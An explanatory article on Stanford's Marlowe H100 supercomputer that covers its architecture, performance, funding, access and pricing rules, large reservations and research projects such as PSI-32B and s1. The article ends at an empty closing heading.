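# Marlowe, Stanford University's shared GPU supercomputer

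## What Marlowe is and how it is built

Marlowe is a Stanford University supercomputer with 248 NVIDIA H100 chips. Researchers from all seven of the university's schools share it for calculations too large for a single computer, especially training AI models. It is named after Philip Marlowe, the private detective in Raymond Chandler's novels. The machine is at SLAC, the accelerator laboratory beside the campus, according to *Marlowe*, a page by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which manages it. *Stanford welcomes first GPU-based supercomputer* (2024), from the university's news service, Stanford Report, puts the investment at $30 million, including staff and operations.

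### Some basic terms

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations at once. An ordinary processor (a CPU) has a few dozen powerful cores that each run their own instructions, while a GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers. Engineers developed this design to draw images, but it also suits neural networks, because training them consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The H100, which NVIDIA announced in 2022, has 80 GB of memory.

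Each of Marlowe's servers, called nodes, has eight GPUs. Stanford allocates and bills time in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, so a job that occupies a whole node for ten hours uses 80 GPU-hours.

No program keeps a GPU at top speed the whole time, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. Model FLOPS utilization (MFU) is the share of the GPUs' peak speed that a training run uses (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). According to Stanford HAI's *Events & Updates*, in February 2026 a Stanford team test-trained a model with 80 billion parameters on 192 of Marlowe's GPUs for 24 hours and reached an MFU of 45 percent.

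The same run shows why large models need many GPUs. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, 80 billion of them take up 160 GB, the entire memory of two H100s. Training needs much more memory because the software also stores a correction, a more exact copy and two running averages for each parameter. In a common setup, the total is about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.28 TB, which fills 16 H100s before any training data is loaded. Using many GPUs also saves time. The 24-hour test used 4,608 GPU-hours, so a single GPU would have needed 192 days, even if it could hold the model.

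When a model runs across many chips, each chip holds part of one calculation, and the chips have to exchange intermediate results at every step. If the results arrive late, expensive hardware stands idle. Marlowe therefore differs from a room full of separate GPU servers mainly in its wiring.

### From the chip to the cluster

Each node is a DGX H100, a server that NVIDIA designs and sells as a unit. It has eight GPUs, two Intel processors with 112 cores in total, and 2 TB of ordinary memory. It also has 30 TB of local flash storage, according to Stanford Data Science's *Free Introductory GPU Hours to Unlock Marlowe's Potential for Breakthrough Research*. NVIDIA's NVLink connection lets any two GPUs in a node exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

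Data travels between nodes over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers that moves data straight from one machine's memory to another's with little work for the processors. Each GPU has its own InfiniBand link of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. NVLink carries 450 gigabytes per second each way, so a GPU can exchange data with GPUs in its own node nine times as fast as with those in another node. Programmers therefore try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside a node.

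Marlowe has 31 nodes. Stanford's *Marlowe Tech Specs* list it as one "scalable unit" of the SuperPOD, NVIDIA's standard design for joining many of its GPU servers into one cluster. In its reference architecture for H100 systems, NVIDIA (2023) defines that unit as 32 servers but lists only 31 for a one-unit cluster because, according to a footnote, one server must be left out to make room for "UFM connectivity". UFM, the Unified Fabric Manager, is an appliance that monitors and manages the InfiniBand network.

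The manager takes the place of a whole server because of the limited number of switch ports. A one-unit cluster has eight "leaf" switches, which connect to the servers, and four "spine" switches, which connect the leaves to one another. Each leaf has 32 ports for servers, making 256 in total. Every server needs eight ports, one per GPU, so 32 servers would use all 256 and leave none for the manager. With 31 servers, the GPUs use 248 ports and the manager uses four. Larger clusters also lose only one server, so NVIDIA's four-unit version has 127 servers instead of 128.

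NVIDIA also specifies how the servers are cabled to the switches. The first GPU of every server connects to one leaf switch, the second GPU of every server to another, and so on through all eight, a layout NVIDIA calls "rail-optimized". Two GPUs in the same position are therefore only one switch apart, whichever servers they are in. Traffic between GPUs in different positions has to go up through a spine switch and down to another leaf switch.

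The compute network is one of four on Marlowe. A second InfiniBand network, also at 400 gigabits per second, connects the nodes to 2.5 petabytes (2.5 million gigabytes) of scratch storage, the fast shared space for data that jobs are currently using. Scratch runs on Lustre, a file system that spreads files over many storage servers so that many nodes can read at once. Another 3 petabytes hold home directories and project files, which the nodes reach over Ethernet at 100 gigabits per second. A further Ethernet network connects Marlowe to the campus and the internet. NVIDIA keeps storage traffic off the compute network so that storage and compute traffic do not slow each other down. The Ethernet route to the second storage system also lets administrators get into the nodes if the fast storage fails.

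### One training step across the nodes

Suppose a group trains a language model with 20 billion parameters on all 31 nodes. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs 320 GB, which fits in the 640 GB of GPU memory in one node. Each node can therefore hold a complete copy, with each GPU storing one eighth of every layer. The timings below are rough calculations from the published link speeds.

At the start of the step, each node fetches its own portion of the training text from scratch storage over the storage network. Training reads the same data repeatedly, and text datasets are often small enough to stay in a node's own memory or flash after the first read, so this link may carry little traffic. But for video and high-resolution images, NVIDIA puts the need at 4 gigabytes per second for each GPU, from datasets that easily exceed 30 TB.

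The text then passes through the model layer by layer. Each GPU does the multiplications for its eighth of each layer, and the eight GPUs combine their partial results over NVLink before the next layer can start. They then work backward through the layers, again combining results at each one, as the software calculates corrections to each parameter, called gradients, that would reduce the model's error.

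The 31 copies now have different gradients because each node has processed different text, so the nodes average the gradients over InfiniBand to keep the copies in sync. Each GPU holds 5 GB of gradients and, with the usual averaging method, sends about twice that amount. Sending 10 GB takes about 0.2 seconds at 50 GB per second. GPUs in the same position on each node hold the same eighth of the model, so the cabling pattern lets their traffic cross only a single switch.

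For comparison, the step's arithmetic would take about four seconds with a batch of four million tokens (fragments of words) and an MFU of 45 percent. Over an office network of one gigabit per second per GPU, the averaging would take 80 seconds instead of 0.2, and the GPUs would be idle roughly 95 percent of the time.

Each GPU then updates its part of the model and the next step begins. From time to time, the software saves to scratch a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model from which training can resume after a fault. Training usually stops during the save. A checkpoint of our invented model would be about 240 GB and would take 12 seconds to write at 20 GB per second, the middle of three write speeds that NVIDIA suggests for a cluster of this size.

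### How fast it is

Stanford gives Marlowe's computing power as 11.1 petaflops (11.1 million billion operations per second), but does not say which test or precision the figure is based on. A GPU's speed depends heavily on precision, which is the number of bits used for each number.

Stanford's figure of 11.1 petaflops almost certainly refers to 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits and is standard in scientific simulation. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, also uses 64-bit arithmetic in its benchmark, Linpack. Divided among 248 GPUs, 11.1 petaflops is about 45 teraflops (trillion operations per second) each. A small Samsung cluster with the same model of H100 scored 3.82 petaflops on Linpack, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for June. Its core count is consistent with 80 GPUs, or about 48 teraflops each, which is close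 enough to suggest that Stanford's figure is a Linpack result or an estimate of one.

AI training rarely needs 16 decimal digits of precision. Neural networks train well with 16-bit numbers, and with 8-bit numbers for some operations. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are much smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and memory can deliver more of these numbers per second. NVIDIA rates one DGX H100 at 32 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, so 31 nodes total 992 petaflops, about ninety times Stanford's figure.

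That advertised peak assumes that half the numbers in one of the tables are zeros, which the chip can skip. Without that assumption, and at the 16 bits more usual in training, Marlowe's peak is around 245 petaflops, 22 times the 64-bit figure. Real programs run below the peak. If the team that reached 45 percent MFU calculated it against the 16-bit peak, as is usual, its 192 GPUs sustained about 85 petaflops. In measurements from TOP500's *Highlights* (2024) for November of that year, Japan's TSUBAME 4.0, another H100 machine, ran Linpack 7.5 times faster with a version that does most of its work at lower precision and still reaches a 64-bit answer.

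*Welcome to Marlowe*, the introduction to Stanford's user manual, describes the machine as "among the top 100 most powerful computing clusters on the planet". This was true for a few months at most. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2024) for June 2024, a system needed 9.44 petaflops to enter the top 100 that month, just before or during Marlowe's installation. By November 2024, one month after Marlowe ran its first user jobs, the threshold had risen above Marlowe's performance.

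| TOP500 list | Needed for 100th place (petaflops) | Needed for 500th place (petaflops) | Where 11.1 petaflops would rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 9.44 | 2.13 | inside the top 100 |
| November 2024 | 12.21 | 2.31 | between 101st and 122nd |
| June 2026 | 21.85 | 2.66 | between 117th and 192nd |

TOP500 (2026) reported that thresholds across the lower ranks rose again in November 2026. The last place on that list required 2.857 petaflops, according to the Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). Marlowe would still qualify easily. But the TOP500 ranks only systems whose owners submit a result, and 翁 notes that much new hardware now goes into AI data centers instead of traditional supercomputers. Marlowe's rank among all clusters is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

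### When it started, and how it differs from Sherlock

Accounts of Marlowe's launch give different dates because they refer to different events. The hardware was installed in the summer of 2024. Users could first run work on it on October 18, 2024, according to Stanford HAI, and a trial period with selected groups followed. Stanford is referring to this first use when it dates the machine to October or the fall of 2024, as in *Marlowe* (2025), the university's technical overview. In December, Stanford Report announced that applications from the whole research community would open on January 15, 2025. The cluster opened to Stanford's researchers on January 24.

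The headline of that announcement called Marlowe Stanford's "first GPU-based supercomputer", but the university had run GPU clusters before. In the mid-2010s it ran XStream, a Cray cluster built around GPUs. It also already had Sherlock, an older shared cluster with mixed hardware, which has more than 1,000 GPUs and serves over 8,000 users, according to NVIDIA's customer story *Stanford’s DGX SuperPOD Marlowe Helps Researchers Scale AI and Data-Driven Discovery*. Stanford HAI more carefully calls Marlowe the "first large-scale GPU computational instrument" in one place. Marlowe has fewer GPUs than Sherlock, but all 248 are the same model on one fast network, so a single job can spread over most of the machine. Sherlock's more varied GPUs suit many smaller jobs running side by side.

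NVIDIA writes in its customer story that researchers use over 18 million GPU-hours a year "across Stanford's entire compute ecosystem", which includes Sherlock and departmental clusters as well as Marlowe. Marlowe's 248 GPUs would deliver 2,172,480 GPU-hours if they ran for all 8,760 hours of a year, about 12 percent of NVIDIA's total. Actual output is lower, as expected with maintenance and gaps between jobs. Stanford HAI reported that Marlowe passed 3 million GPU-hours on August 31, 2026, about 22 months after the first user jobs. It could have delivered at most about 4.06 million in that time, so its average use was roughly 74 percent, including the trial period.

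## Who pays for Marlowe, who runs it and who may use it

Stanford bought Marlowe with its own money and still covers most of the cost of running it. In December 2024, Stanford Report announced that the university would invest $30 million to buy the hardware, hire research data scientists, operate the machine and help research groups work together. The catalog entry for the university's 2025 technical overview lists Stanford University as the only funder. David Studdert, the Vice Provost and Dean of Research (VPDoR), attributed the investment to the university's president and provost in *Research Communication from VPDoR for Chairs and Directors* (2024).

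Stanford has not published how much of the $30 million it spent on hardware or how many years the money has to last, but a price list from Arizona State University gives a rough idea of the hardware's share. In November 2024, ASU Research Computing offered a server with four 80 GB H100s for $157,639.67, or about $39,400 per GPU. At that price, Marlowe's 248 GPUs would cost $9.8 million. Marlowe also needed its InfiniBand networks and 5.5 petabytes of storage, and its nodes have twice as much ordinary memory per GPU as the Arizona server. Unless Stanford negotiated a large discount, the hardware probably cost more than $10 million, which would leave less than $20 million for staff and operations.

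Stanford Report's *Stanford FY27 budget invests in faculty, students, and staff amid continued uncertainty* (2026) does not mention Marlowe. The budget Provost Jenny Martinez presented in June 2026 includes $10.4 billion in expenses, so the $30 million for Marlowe is about 0.3 percent of one year's spending. But the university faces a higher federal tax on its endowment, which it expects to cost $250 million a year on average, and it has frozen hiring for staff positions paid from general funds. Salaries and electricity are yearly costs, so Marlowe will need more money when the $30 million runs out.

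### Who does what

Studdert's office sets Marlowe's prices. It consulted an executive committee of faculty and staff with expertise in computing, AI and data science before announcing the first prices in June 2025, according to Stanford VPDoR's *Update on Federal research funding, MOU Policy changes, New Rates for Marlowe* (2025). Stanford Research Computing, the part of University IT that also runs Sherlock, operates Marlowe.

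Stanford Data Science, a university-wide initiative, led the planning and managed Marlowe for its first year and a half. In May 2026 the university announced that it was merging this initiative into Stanford HAI, which kept its name and its director, the computer scientist James Landay. According to Stanford Report's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute*, HAI brought a network of more than 400 scholars to the merger, and Stanford Data Science brought Marlowe and a fellowship program. Marlowe serves every field but now belongs to an institute devoted to AI. Craig Kapfer, who led the research data science team before the merger, still leads it and directs Marlowe.

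Emmanuel Candès, a professor of mathematics and statistics, launched Stanford Data Science and led the effort to set up the cluster. In 2024, he and Curt Langlotz, a professor who was also a senior administrator in Studdert's office, chaired the committee that worked out the first rules on governance and access. Candès is now an associate director of HAI, responsible for computing resources. He is also Marlowe's faculty director and sets its scientific direction, according to Stanford HAI's *About Marlowe*. Stanford HAI's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale* features both professors' own research using the machine. Faculty who campaign for a shared scientific instrument usually need it themselves, but this makes clear rules for dividing up the time more important.

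HAI's research data scientists help faculty speed up their code and run it across several nodes. Every principal investigator (PI), the faculty member who leads a research group, gets one of them as a partner, according to Stanford HAI's *Apply for access to Marlowe*. Besides Kapfer and a program manager, Stanford HAI lists only four scientists, two of whom also have appointments elsewhere at Stanford. Marlowe has supported more than 200 research groups, about 50 per scientist, though not all of them are active at once.

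NVIDIA says it worked with Stanford at every level, from the executives who shaped policy to the staff who run the machine. Mark III Systems, which specializes in NVIDIA's SuperPODs, helped install Marlowe and still supports it. NVIDIA's engineers also advise individual research groups in private sessions, which Stanford Data Science advertised in *Elevate Your Research with Marlowe & NVIDIA*. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this work, since researchers who build their programs on its software libraries will find it harder to switch to another company's chips. Neither NVIDIA nor Mark III has a published role in approving applications to use Marlowe.

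### From first account to large project

Only faculty can open an account. A PI fills in a sponsorship form with a short statement of the research area and the expected GPU-hours, and can then add students and postdocs. Stanford usually sets up the account within a week.

New groups get 5,000 free GPU-hours, enough to keep one eight-GPU node busy for 26 days. They must use these hours in the next operating cycle after they join, according to Stanford Data Science. A cycle lasts about 12 weeks. When one ended in early 2026, the Marlowe team disabled all free and project accounts and deleted their scratch data, as it had warned users in Stanford Data Science's *Marlowe Scheduled Maintenance*.

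After using its free hours, a group can continue with Basic Access. Opening the account is free, but running jobs costs money. The jobs are also preemptible, so the system may stop them to make room for jobs with higher priority. A stopped job returns to the queue and starts again from the beginning unless its program has saved a checkpoint. If the program saves one every hour, the job loses at most an hour of work.

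Groups that need more certainty apply for a Medium project, with up to 10,000 GPU-hours per cycle, or a Large project, with more. Their jobs are not preemptible. Slurm, the software that schedules jobs, has three queues, and a group's account type determines which it can use, according to Stanford HAI's *SLURM on Marlowe*.

| Queue | Who uses it | Largest job | Price per GPU-hour since September 2026 |
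|---|---|---|---|
| Preempt | Basic Access accounts | varies with demand | $0.25 |
| Batch | Medium projects and groups with free hours | 16 nodes for 2 days | $0.30, or free for new groups |
| Hero | Large projects | 31 nodes for 30 days | $0.30 |

New groups' free hours therefore have better protection than the Basic Access hours they pay for later. A Medium project can use up its time quickly. Its full 10,000 GPU-hours keep only five GPUs busy for 12 weeks, and one batch job of the maximum size uses 6,144 GPU-hours. The whole machine can deliver about 500,000 GPU-hours in a cycle, so 50 full Medium projects would fill it.

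### How Stanford reviews applications

Applicants for Medium and Large projects write a two-to-four-page statement about their computing needs. Under Stanford HAI's *Project application guide*, staff consider each applicant group's experience with GPU clusters, its software and resource requirements, and how efficiently its code runs. They also ask why the group cannot use a laboratory's own machines, a commercial cloud or Sherlock instead.

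Groups can show efficiency with their MFU or with scaling studies, which measure how a program performs as it gets more GPUs. A program that runs three times as fast on four nodes as on one uses them fairly well. If it runs only one and a half times as fast, more than half of the added capacity is wasted, and the group would do better to fix the code first. Large projects need strong evidence of efficiency.

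None of these criteria covers the importance of the science. In 2025, a Stanford application page listed "high-impact science" as a priority and required significant scientific merit. Applicants still describe their expected results, but under the current guide, those proposing Medium projects should concentrate on computing instead of a full scientific case. Computing specialists can quickly judge a proposal on its computing, but this does not help them choose between two well-prepared projects when there is only enough computing time for one.

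Staff at Stanford HAI now review applications for Large projects. Under Stanford Data Science's older *Getting Access*, a faculty committee reviewed them, but HAI took over Marlowe in 2026 and its documents are more recent. According to HAI's *Getting Started*, the institute's own team reviews applications, and under its project guide staff review the statements for both project sizes. Faculty may still advise on the largest runs, but neither HAI document gives them a formal role.

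Marlowe accepts only data that Stanford classes as low or moderate risk, and users are responsible for checking that theirs qualifies. Stanford Data Science rules out health records covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA and other personally identifiable information. This mainly affects medical researchers, who have to use other systems for work on identifiable patient records. Stanford Research Computing runs two secure platforms, Nero and Carina.

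### Prices and the size of the subsidy

Marlowe was free until July 9, 2025. Since then, research groups have paid the university a recharge, an internal fee for using a shared facility.

| Prices from | Preemptible, per GPU-hour | Non-preemptible, per GPU-hour | 10,000 non-preemptible GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9, 2025 | $0.75 | $1.25 | $12,500 |
| January 1, 2026 | $0.20 | $0.25 | $2,500 |
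| September 1, 2026 | $0.25 | $0.30 | $3,000 |

The original prices lasted only a few months. By the start of the autumn quarter, Studdert's office was offering all users discounts, according to Stanford VPDoR's message to department chairs, *Updates on Federal Agency Activities, Marlowe, C-ShaRP; Research Support Services* (2025). The preemptible rate was down to $0.15 until the end of the year, according to Stanford Data Science's *Marlowe Recharge*. The latest rates run until August 31, 2027. Project storage has cost $20 per terabyte per month throughout.

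Stanford has not explained the cut, but weak demand at the original prices is a likely reason. In December 2024, Candès told Stanford Report, "I fully expect Marlowe will be oversubscribed on day one." Less than a year later, Studdert was encouraging faculty to try the machine and pointing newcomers to the free hours. The charges also came at a bad time, because many research groups depend on federal grants and the government had terminated 82 of Stanford's by September 24, 2025.

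Stanford Data Science warned that rates could change again, particularly if users held more time than the machine could deliver. The university therefore seems to use prices partly to manage demand. If so, the September 2026 increase may mean that Marlowe was filling up.

Users pay a small part of Marlowe's cost. If the $30 million covers everything for five years and all 248 GPUs run continuously, Marlowe would deliver 10.9 million GPU-hours at a cost of $2.76 each. A group paying $0.30 an hour would cover 11 percent of that. Stanford would collect about $650,000 a year, or $3.3 million over five years. At the original rate of $1.25 an hour, it could have collected $13.6 million, nearly half of its investment.

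The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the money lasts five years. At full use, the cost is $4.60 per GPU-hour if the money lasts three years and $1.97 if it lasts seven. At Marlowe's average use so far, roughly 74 percent, the five-year cost rises to $3.73 per GPU-hour and the yearly income falls to about $480,000. Free and preemptible hours reduce the income further.

Cloud companies charge far more than Marlowe does. In 2026, one of them, Crusoe, charged $1.50 to $9.90 per GPU-hour depending on the chip, so even its cheapest GPU cost five times Marlowe's top rate. Research groups pay so little for Marlowe mainly because the university pays the rest. Stanford's own cost of $2.76 per GPU-hour is within Crusoe's range, so owning the machine may have saved the university little compared with renting, although the $30 million also pays for the data scientists' help.

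### Who waits when one team takes most of the machine

For the largest runs, Marlowe's staff reserve most of the machine for one team. In July 2026, they did this for Kay Giesecke, a professor in Management Science and Engineering, whose team wanted to optimize its hyperparameters before a larger project. Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose before training starts, such as how much the model changes at each step. Finding good ones means training many versions of a model and comparing them.

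Staff told Marlowe's users about the run on Wednesday, July 8. At 3 p.m. that Friday, they stopped the batch queue from starting new jobs and put running jobs back in the queue. Giesecke's team then had up to 24 of the 31 nodes, or 192 GPUs, until 7 a.m. on Monday, according to Stanford HAI's *Scaling Run Completed* (2026). Other groups could submit batch jobs over the weekend, but those jobs waited until the run ended.

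In 64 hours, the team could use at most 12,288 GPU-hours. At the then-current rate of $0.25 per GPU-hour, the bill would have been about $3,070. On the five-year estimate, the same hours cost Stanford about $34,000. The published prices include no surcharge for reservations, so a team pays the same rate however many other jobs its reservation displaces.

The preemptible queue stayed open, presumably on the seven remaining nodes. Batch jobs normally displace preemptible jobs, but that weekend they waited while preemptible jobs ran. A batch user in a hurry could have resubmitted a job through a Basic Access account, at the risk of having it preempted. Batch jobs can run for at most two days, so the two days' notice allowed nearly all those already running when it went out to finish before the reservation began.

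Other reservations have been longer. Stanford HAI's *First Hero Run Scheduled* (2026) gave two weeks' notice of a 30-day reservation of 192 GPUs for the neuroscientist Dan Yamins, starting on May 27. Stanford HAI later gave six days' notice that the computer scientist Jure Leskovec's team would have up to 192 GPUs for a week in September. Together with Giesecke's weekend, these reservations took up about 40 of the 111 days from May 27 to September 15.

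The argument for such runs is that Marlowe's expensive InfiniBand network is meant for them. If 200 research groups shared the machine equally, each would get about one and a quarter GPUs and would hardly need that network. A job that needs 192 GPUs can run at Stanford only if it gets most of Marlowe, while a small job can also wait or move to Sherlock.

Small users have a reasonable complaint when the queue stops for days, though. Much research is iterative, so a delay at one step holds up every later step. Groups may also have conference or grant deadlines. Because a project's hours expire with its cycle, a group that loses several weeks may not have time to use its full allotment.

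A weekend reservation with two days' notice seems reasonable for a run that could not happen otherwise. A 30-day reservation is harder to justify because it lasts more than a third of a cycle and takes up to 138,240 GPU-hours, nearly as many as 14 full Medium projects. Deciding whether the result justifies that many GPU-hours requires scientific judgment, but the published review criteria deal only with computing.

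## What researchers have done with Marlowe

According to Stanford HAI, Marlowe had supported more than 200 research groups by November 24, 2026. By the end of August it had delivered more than 3 million GPU-hours, about 74 percent of its GPUs' capacity since the first user jobs.

Average utilization of 74 percent means that researchers want the machine, but not necessarily that they use it efficiently. Clusters normally count a GPU as busy whenever a job occupies it, even if the chip is waiting for data. If every job had matched the 45 percent MFU of the February 2026 test run, Marlowe would have done about a third of the arithmetic it could have done, and many jobs were probably less efficient than that. Some of the 3 million GPU-hours must also have gone into work that preempted jobs later had to repeat.

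Use may also have varied widely around the average. Marlowe's prices changed so sharply that it could have been half empty in the autumn of 2025 and full by the following summer.

Groups do not share the time equally. Three million GPU-hours among 200 groups is an average of 15,000 each. The first 5,000 for each group account for at most one million, so at least two million went to groups that had already received 5,000. One project in 2026 could use up to 138,240 GPU-hours.

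### The month-long PSI-32B run

That project belongs to Dan Yamins, an associate professor of psychology and computer science. His team had also done the February test of a model with 80 billion parameters. That 24-hour run was far too short to produce a finished model.

According to Stanford HAI, the main run began on May 27 with a smaller network, PSI-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Stanford's *Training Brain-Scale Neural Networks on Marlowe* lists the planned model as PSI2-30B, with 30 billion parameters. This is evidently the same project, since both sources describe a dedicated 30-day run on 24 nodes. At the listed rate of $0.25 per GPU-hour, the full reservation would cost about $34,600.

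Stanford has not explained why the model shrank from 80 billion parameters to 32 billion, but a rough calculation suggests that the larger model would have seen too little data for its size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. At 45 percent MFU, a 30-day run could process about 460 billion tokens with the larger model, or fewer than six per parameter, compared with about 1.2 trillion with the smaller one, or 36 per parameter. A common rule of thumb for language models is 20 tokens per parameter, though video may be different.

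PSI-32B is a "counterfactual world model", which predicts how a scene would look if something in it changed. Kotar, Lee, Venkatesh and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, explain the method using an earlier model with 7 billion parameters. Their software cuts video frames into small patches and turns each patch into four tokens that describe its content. In front of these it puts a "pointer" token with the patch's position in the frame and in time. Since every patch carries its own address, the model can take in and predict patches in any order, whereas a language model works through a text from beginning to end. Given a set of known patches X and a pointer p to an unknown one, the model (Ψ) calculates a probability for every possible content v:

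Ψ(X, p) = Pr(v at p | X)

Suppose the first frame shows a cup on a table. Given only this frame, the model generates different futures in repeated samples. But a researcher can copy a patch of the cup into the next frame, slightly to the left, and have the model generate the rest. It should then fill in the whole cup at its new position and the part of the table that the cup had hidden. Often, fewer than 10 percent of the next frame's patches are enough to determine the others almost completely.

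The lab also takes measurements by comparing pairs of predictions. To track a point in a video, the software adds a faint dot to the first frame and runs the model with and without it. The point has moved to the patch in the next frame whose probabilities change most. To find an object's outline, the software moves one patch and checks which others move with it. The model needs no labeled examples for either task. The dot method beat four specialized tracking programs on all four measures on DAVIS, a set of real videos, but came first on only one measure on the computer-generated Kubric videos.

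Stanford expected the 30-day run to produce "a landmark result in computational neuroscience", and according to Stanford's *Milestone*, the model's purpose is to study how neural circuits give rise to cognition. Kotar and colleagues are more cautious. On whether their method has anything to do with human neuroscience or cognition, they write, "Frankly, we don't know yet." They designed their network to resemble a language model, partly so that they could reuse efficient existing software for training one. PSI-32B is therefore better described as an AI experiment that may prove useful to neuroscientists.

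By July 1, training had finished and benchmark evaluation was under way, according to Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (2026). Stanford HAI now features the run on Marlowe's home page but gives no benchmark scores. The lab's two more recent papers are about a different model, Ψ-0.6, which has 8 billion parameters and can also read and write text.

Ψ-0.6 relied less on Marlowe. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) report in *Ψ-0.6* that its base training ran on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. That training took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, a little over half of what the PSI-32B reservation could have delivered at 45 percent MFU. The authors also thank the Marlowe team for computing support, so other parts of the work may have run on Marlowe.

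The results for Ψ-0.6 suggest what to look for in PSI-32B. One test, MindCube, has questions about a scene photographed from several positions. Without training on MindCube's questions, Ψ-0.6 answered at most 51.3 percent correctly when it responded directly. It reached 57.7 percent when it first worked out how the camera had moved and picked the photograph that matched the question.

Using models to predict the effects of an event has been less successful. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on what would happen if an object moved, for example whether a table would block the view of a chair. After training on such questions, Ψ-0.6 answered 73.1 percent correctly in simulated rooms. When it first generated a picture of the outcome, its accuracy fell to 50.7 percent, because the pictures lost details that the questions depended on. Random guessing would give 35.8 percent.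 On images from real robot experiments, Ψ-0.6 answered 51.4 percent correctly without generating a picture, compared with 89.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no special training for the test.

A world model is supposed to be useful because it can predict consequences by simulating them, but so far the simulation makes the answers worse. PSI-32B is four times as large as Ψ-0.6. If the pictures it generates are accurate enough to improve its answers, that would be a good reason for month-long runs.

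### The virtual cell and other plans from 2024

Before Marlowe opened, Stanford Report profiled four researchers who planned to use it. One, Jure Leskovec, wanted to simulate a human cell so that biologists could try experiments on a computer before doing them in a laboratory. He planned to start with models of DNA, RNA and proteins, combine them into a single cell, and eventually build up to tissues and organs.

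Leskovec's group is still working on the first stage. Its model has 770 million parameters, according to Stanford's *Researcher profiles*, and the group has measured how performance improves with size. It is aiming for 3 to 15 billion parameters and plans to release the result openly. The group is designing new architectures for biological data instead of adapting a language model.

The group's week-long reservation in September 2026 came to about 32,000 GPU-hours. In its updates through November 24, Stanford HAI reported that the Yamins run and Kay Giesecke's weekend run had finished, but not this one. The group has made progress toward Leskovec's goal, but a working virtual cell is still a long way off.

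The other three had different plans. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist, has collected posts from the Chinese platform Weibo since 2009. She studies how governments censor and manipulate information, but has often had to limit her analyses to short periods, such as the time after Russia invaded Ukraine. She hoped to use Marlowe to cover more years and countries, and to include images, audio and video as well as text.

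Susan Clark, an astrophysicist, models the gas and dust between the stars. Philipp Frank, a postdoc in her group, showed Stanford Report a model of one percent of the Milky Way that had taken a single GPU weeks to produce. The group hoped that Marlowe would cut this to days or hours. Such a program runs faster on more GPUs only if someone first divides the calculation among them.

Health policy expert Sherri Rose wanted to train larger algorithms that detect fraud and unfair payments in American health care. She planned to use simulated and synthetic data, which suits Marlowe because it does not accept identifiable patient records.

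Stanford has since published profiles of 15 faculty members who use Marlowe, including Leskovec but not Pan, Clark or Rose. More than 200 groups use the machine, so the omission does not mean that those three have stopped using it or have published nothing. The selection is narrow. Eight are in the School of Engineering, five in Medicine, and two in Humanities and Sciences. Nearly all of them are training or adapting AI models, whereas two of the four plans from 2024 were mainly about analyzing large datasets. Stanford HAI also features Elizabeth Schumann, an assistant professor of music, whose group is training a model of text and music for a screen-free children's companion.

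### Four smaller projects

The best-known result with a connection to Marlowe is s1, a language model that reasons step by step before it answers. Emmanuel Candès, Marlowe's faculty director, worked on it with his group. The team fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 difficult questions with worked solutions. They also found that if software adds the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop, the model reasons for longer and often finds its own mistakes.

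Stanford describes s1 as "built in part on Marlowe" but doesn't specify which part. The final fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours. Most of the project's GPU time probably went into choosing the 1,000 questions and testing alternatives.

CheXOne, from Curt Langlotz's group, interprets chest X-rays and drafts reports on them. The group trained it on 14.7 million samples covering 36 clinical tasks. In a study with clinical readers, its reports were as good as or better than those of resident physicians in 55 percent of cases.

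Stanford does not say how many GPUs CheXOne needed or how much of the training ran on Marlowe. If the group used patients' images there, it would have had to remove all identifying information first. CheXOne is the first step toward a model trained on Stanford's 2 petabytes of radiology data. Storing that much data on Marlowe would cost $40,000 a month at the project storage rate, more than the GPU time for PSI-32B.

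Jeffrey Glenn, a professor of microbiology and immunology, is using Marlowe to improve AlphaFold3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. These predictions help researchers look for drugs. But because AlphaFold3 was trained on known structures rather than the laws of physics, it sometimes puts atoms in physically impossible positions. Glenn's group corrects this with reinforcement learning. The model generates structures, and a program called Rosetta scores each one by estimating how physically realistic it is. Training then makes the model more likely to generate structures that score well.

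On CASP16, a structure prediction benchmark, this training raised the share of high-quality structures from 13 to 62 percent, according to Stanford. The gain is large, but its importance depends on what "high-quality" means, which Stanford does not specify. If it mainly means physically realistic, the model has improved at what it was trained to do, and its structures may not be much closer to the real ones. The group got this result with a 100-million-parameter test version and is now moving to the full 400-million-parameter model on eight nodes.

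The fourth project, GaussianVision, comes from the groups of Thierry Tambe and Tsachy Weissman. AI models usually take in an image as a grid of pixels, many of which are nearly identical to their neighbors. GaussianVision instead describes the image as a collection of soft-edged colored ellipses, called 2D Gaussian splats, and might need only a few of them for a large patch of blue sky.

The software first has to find the ellipses that best reproduce each image, which is slow. The team's version does this more than 90 times as fast as earlier programs and keeps the GPUs busy about 97 percent of the time, according to NVIDIA, though this does not mean it uses 97 percent of their peak computing speed. The team adapted existing models that combine vision and language to accept ellipses instead of pixels. It retrained less than 14 percent of their parameters, and the adapted models matched or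 beat strong pixel-based ones on key benchmarks. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, accepted the work for 2026.

GaussianVision's connection to Marlowe is the clearest of the four. NVIDIA writes that the team developed the fitting software on the machine and ran thousands of experiments. But NVIDIA sold Stanford the design and is using the project to advertise it.

### What Marlowe made possible and what it made faster

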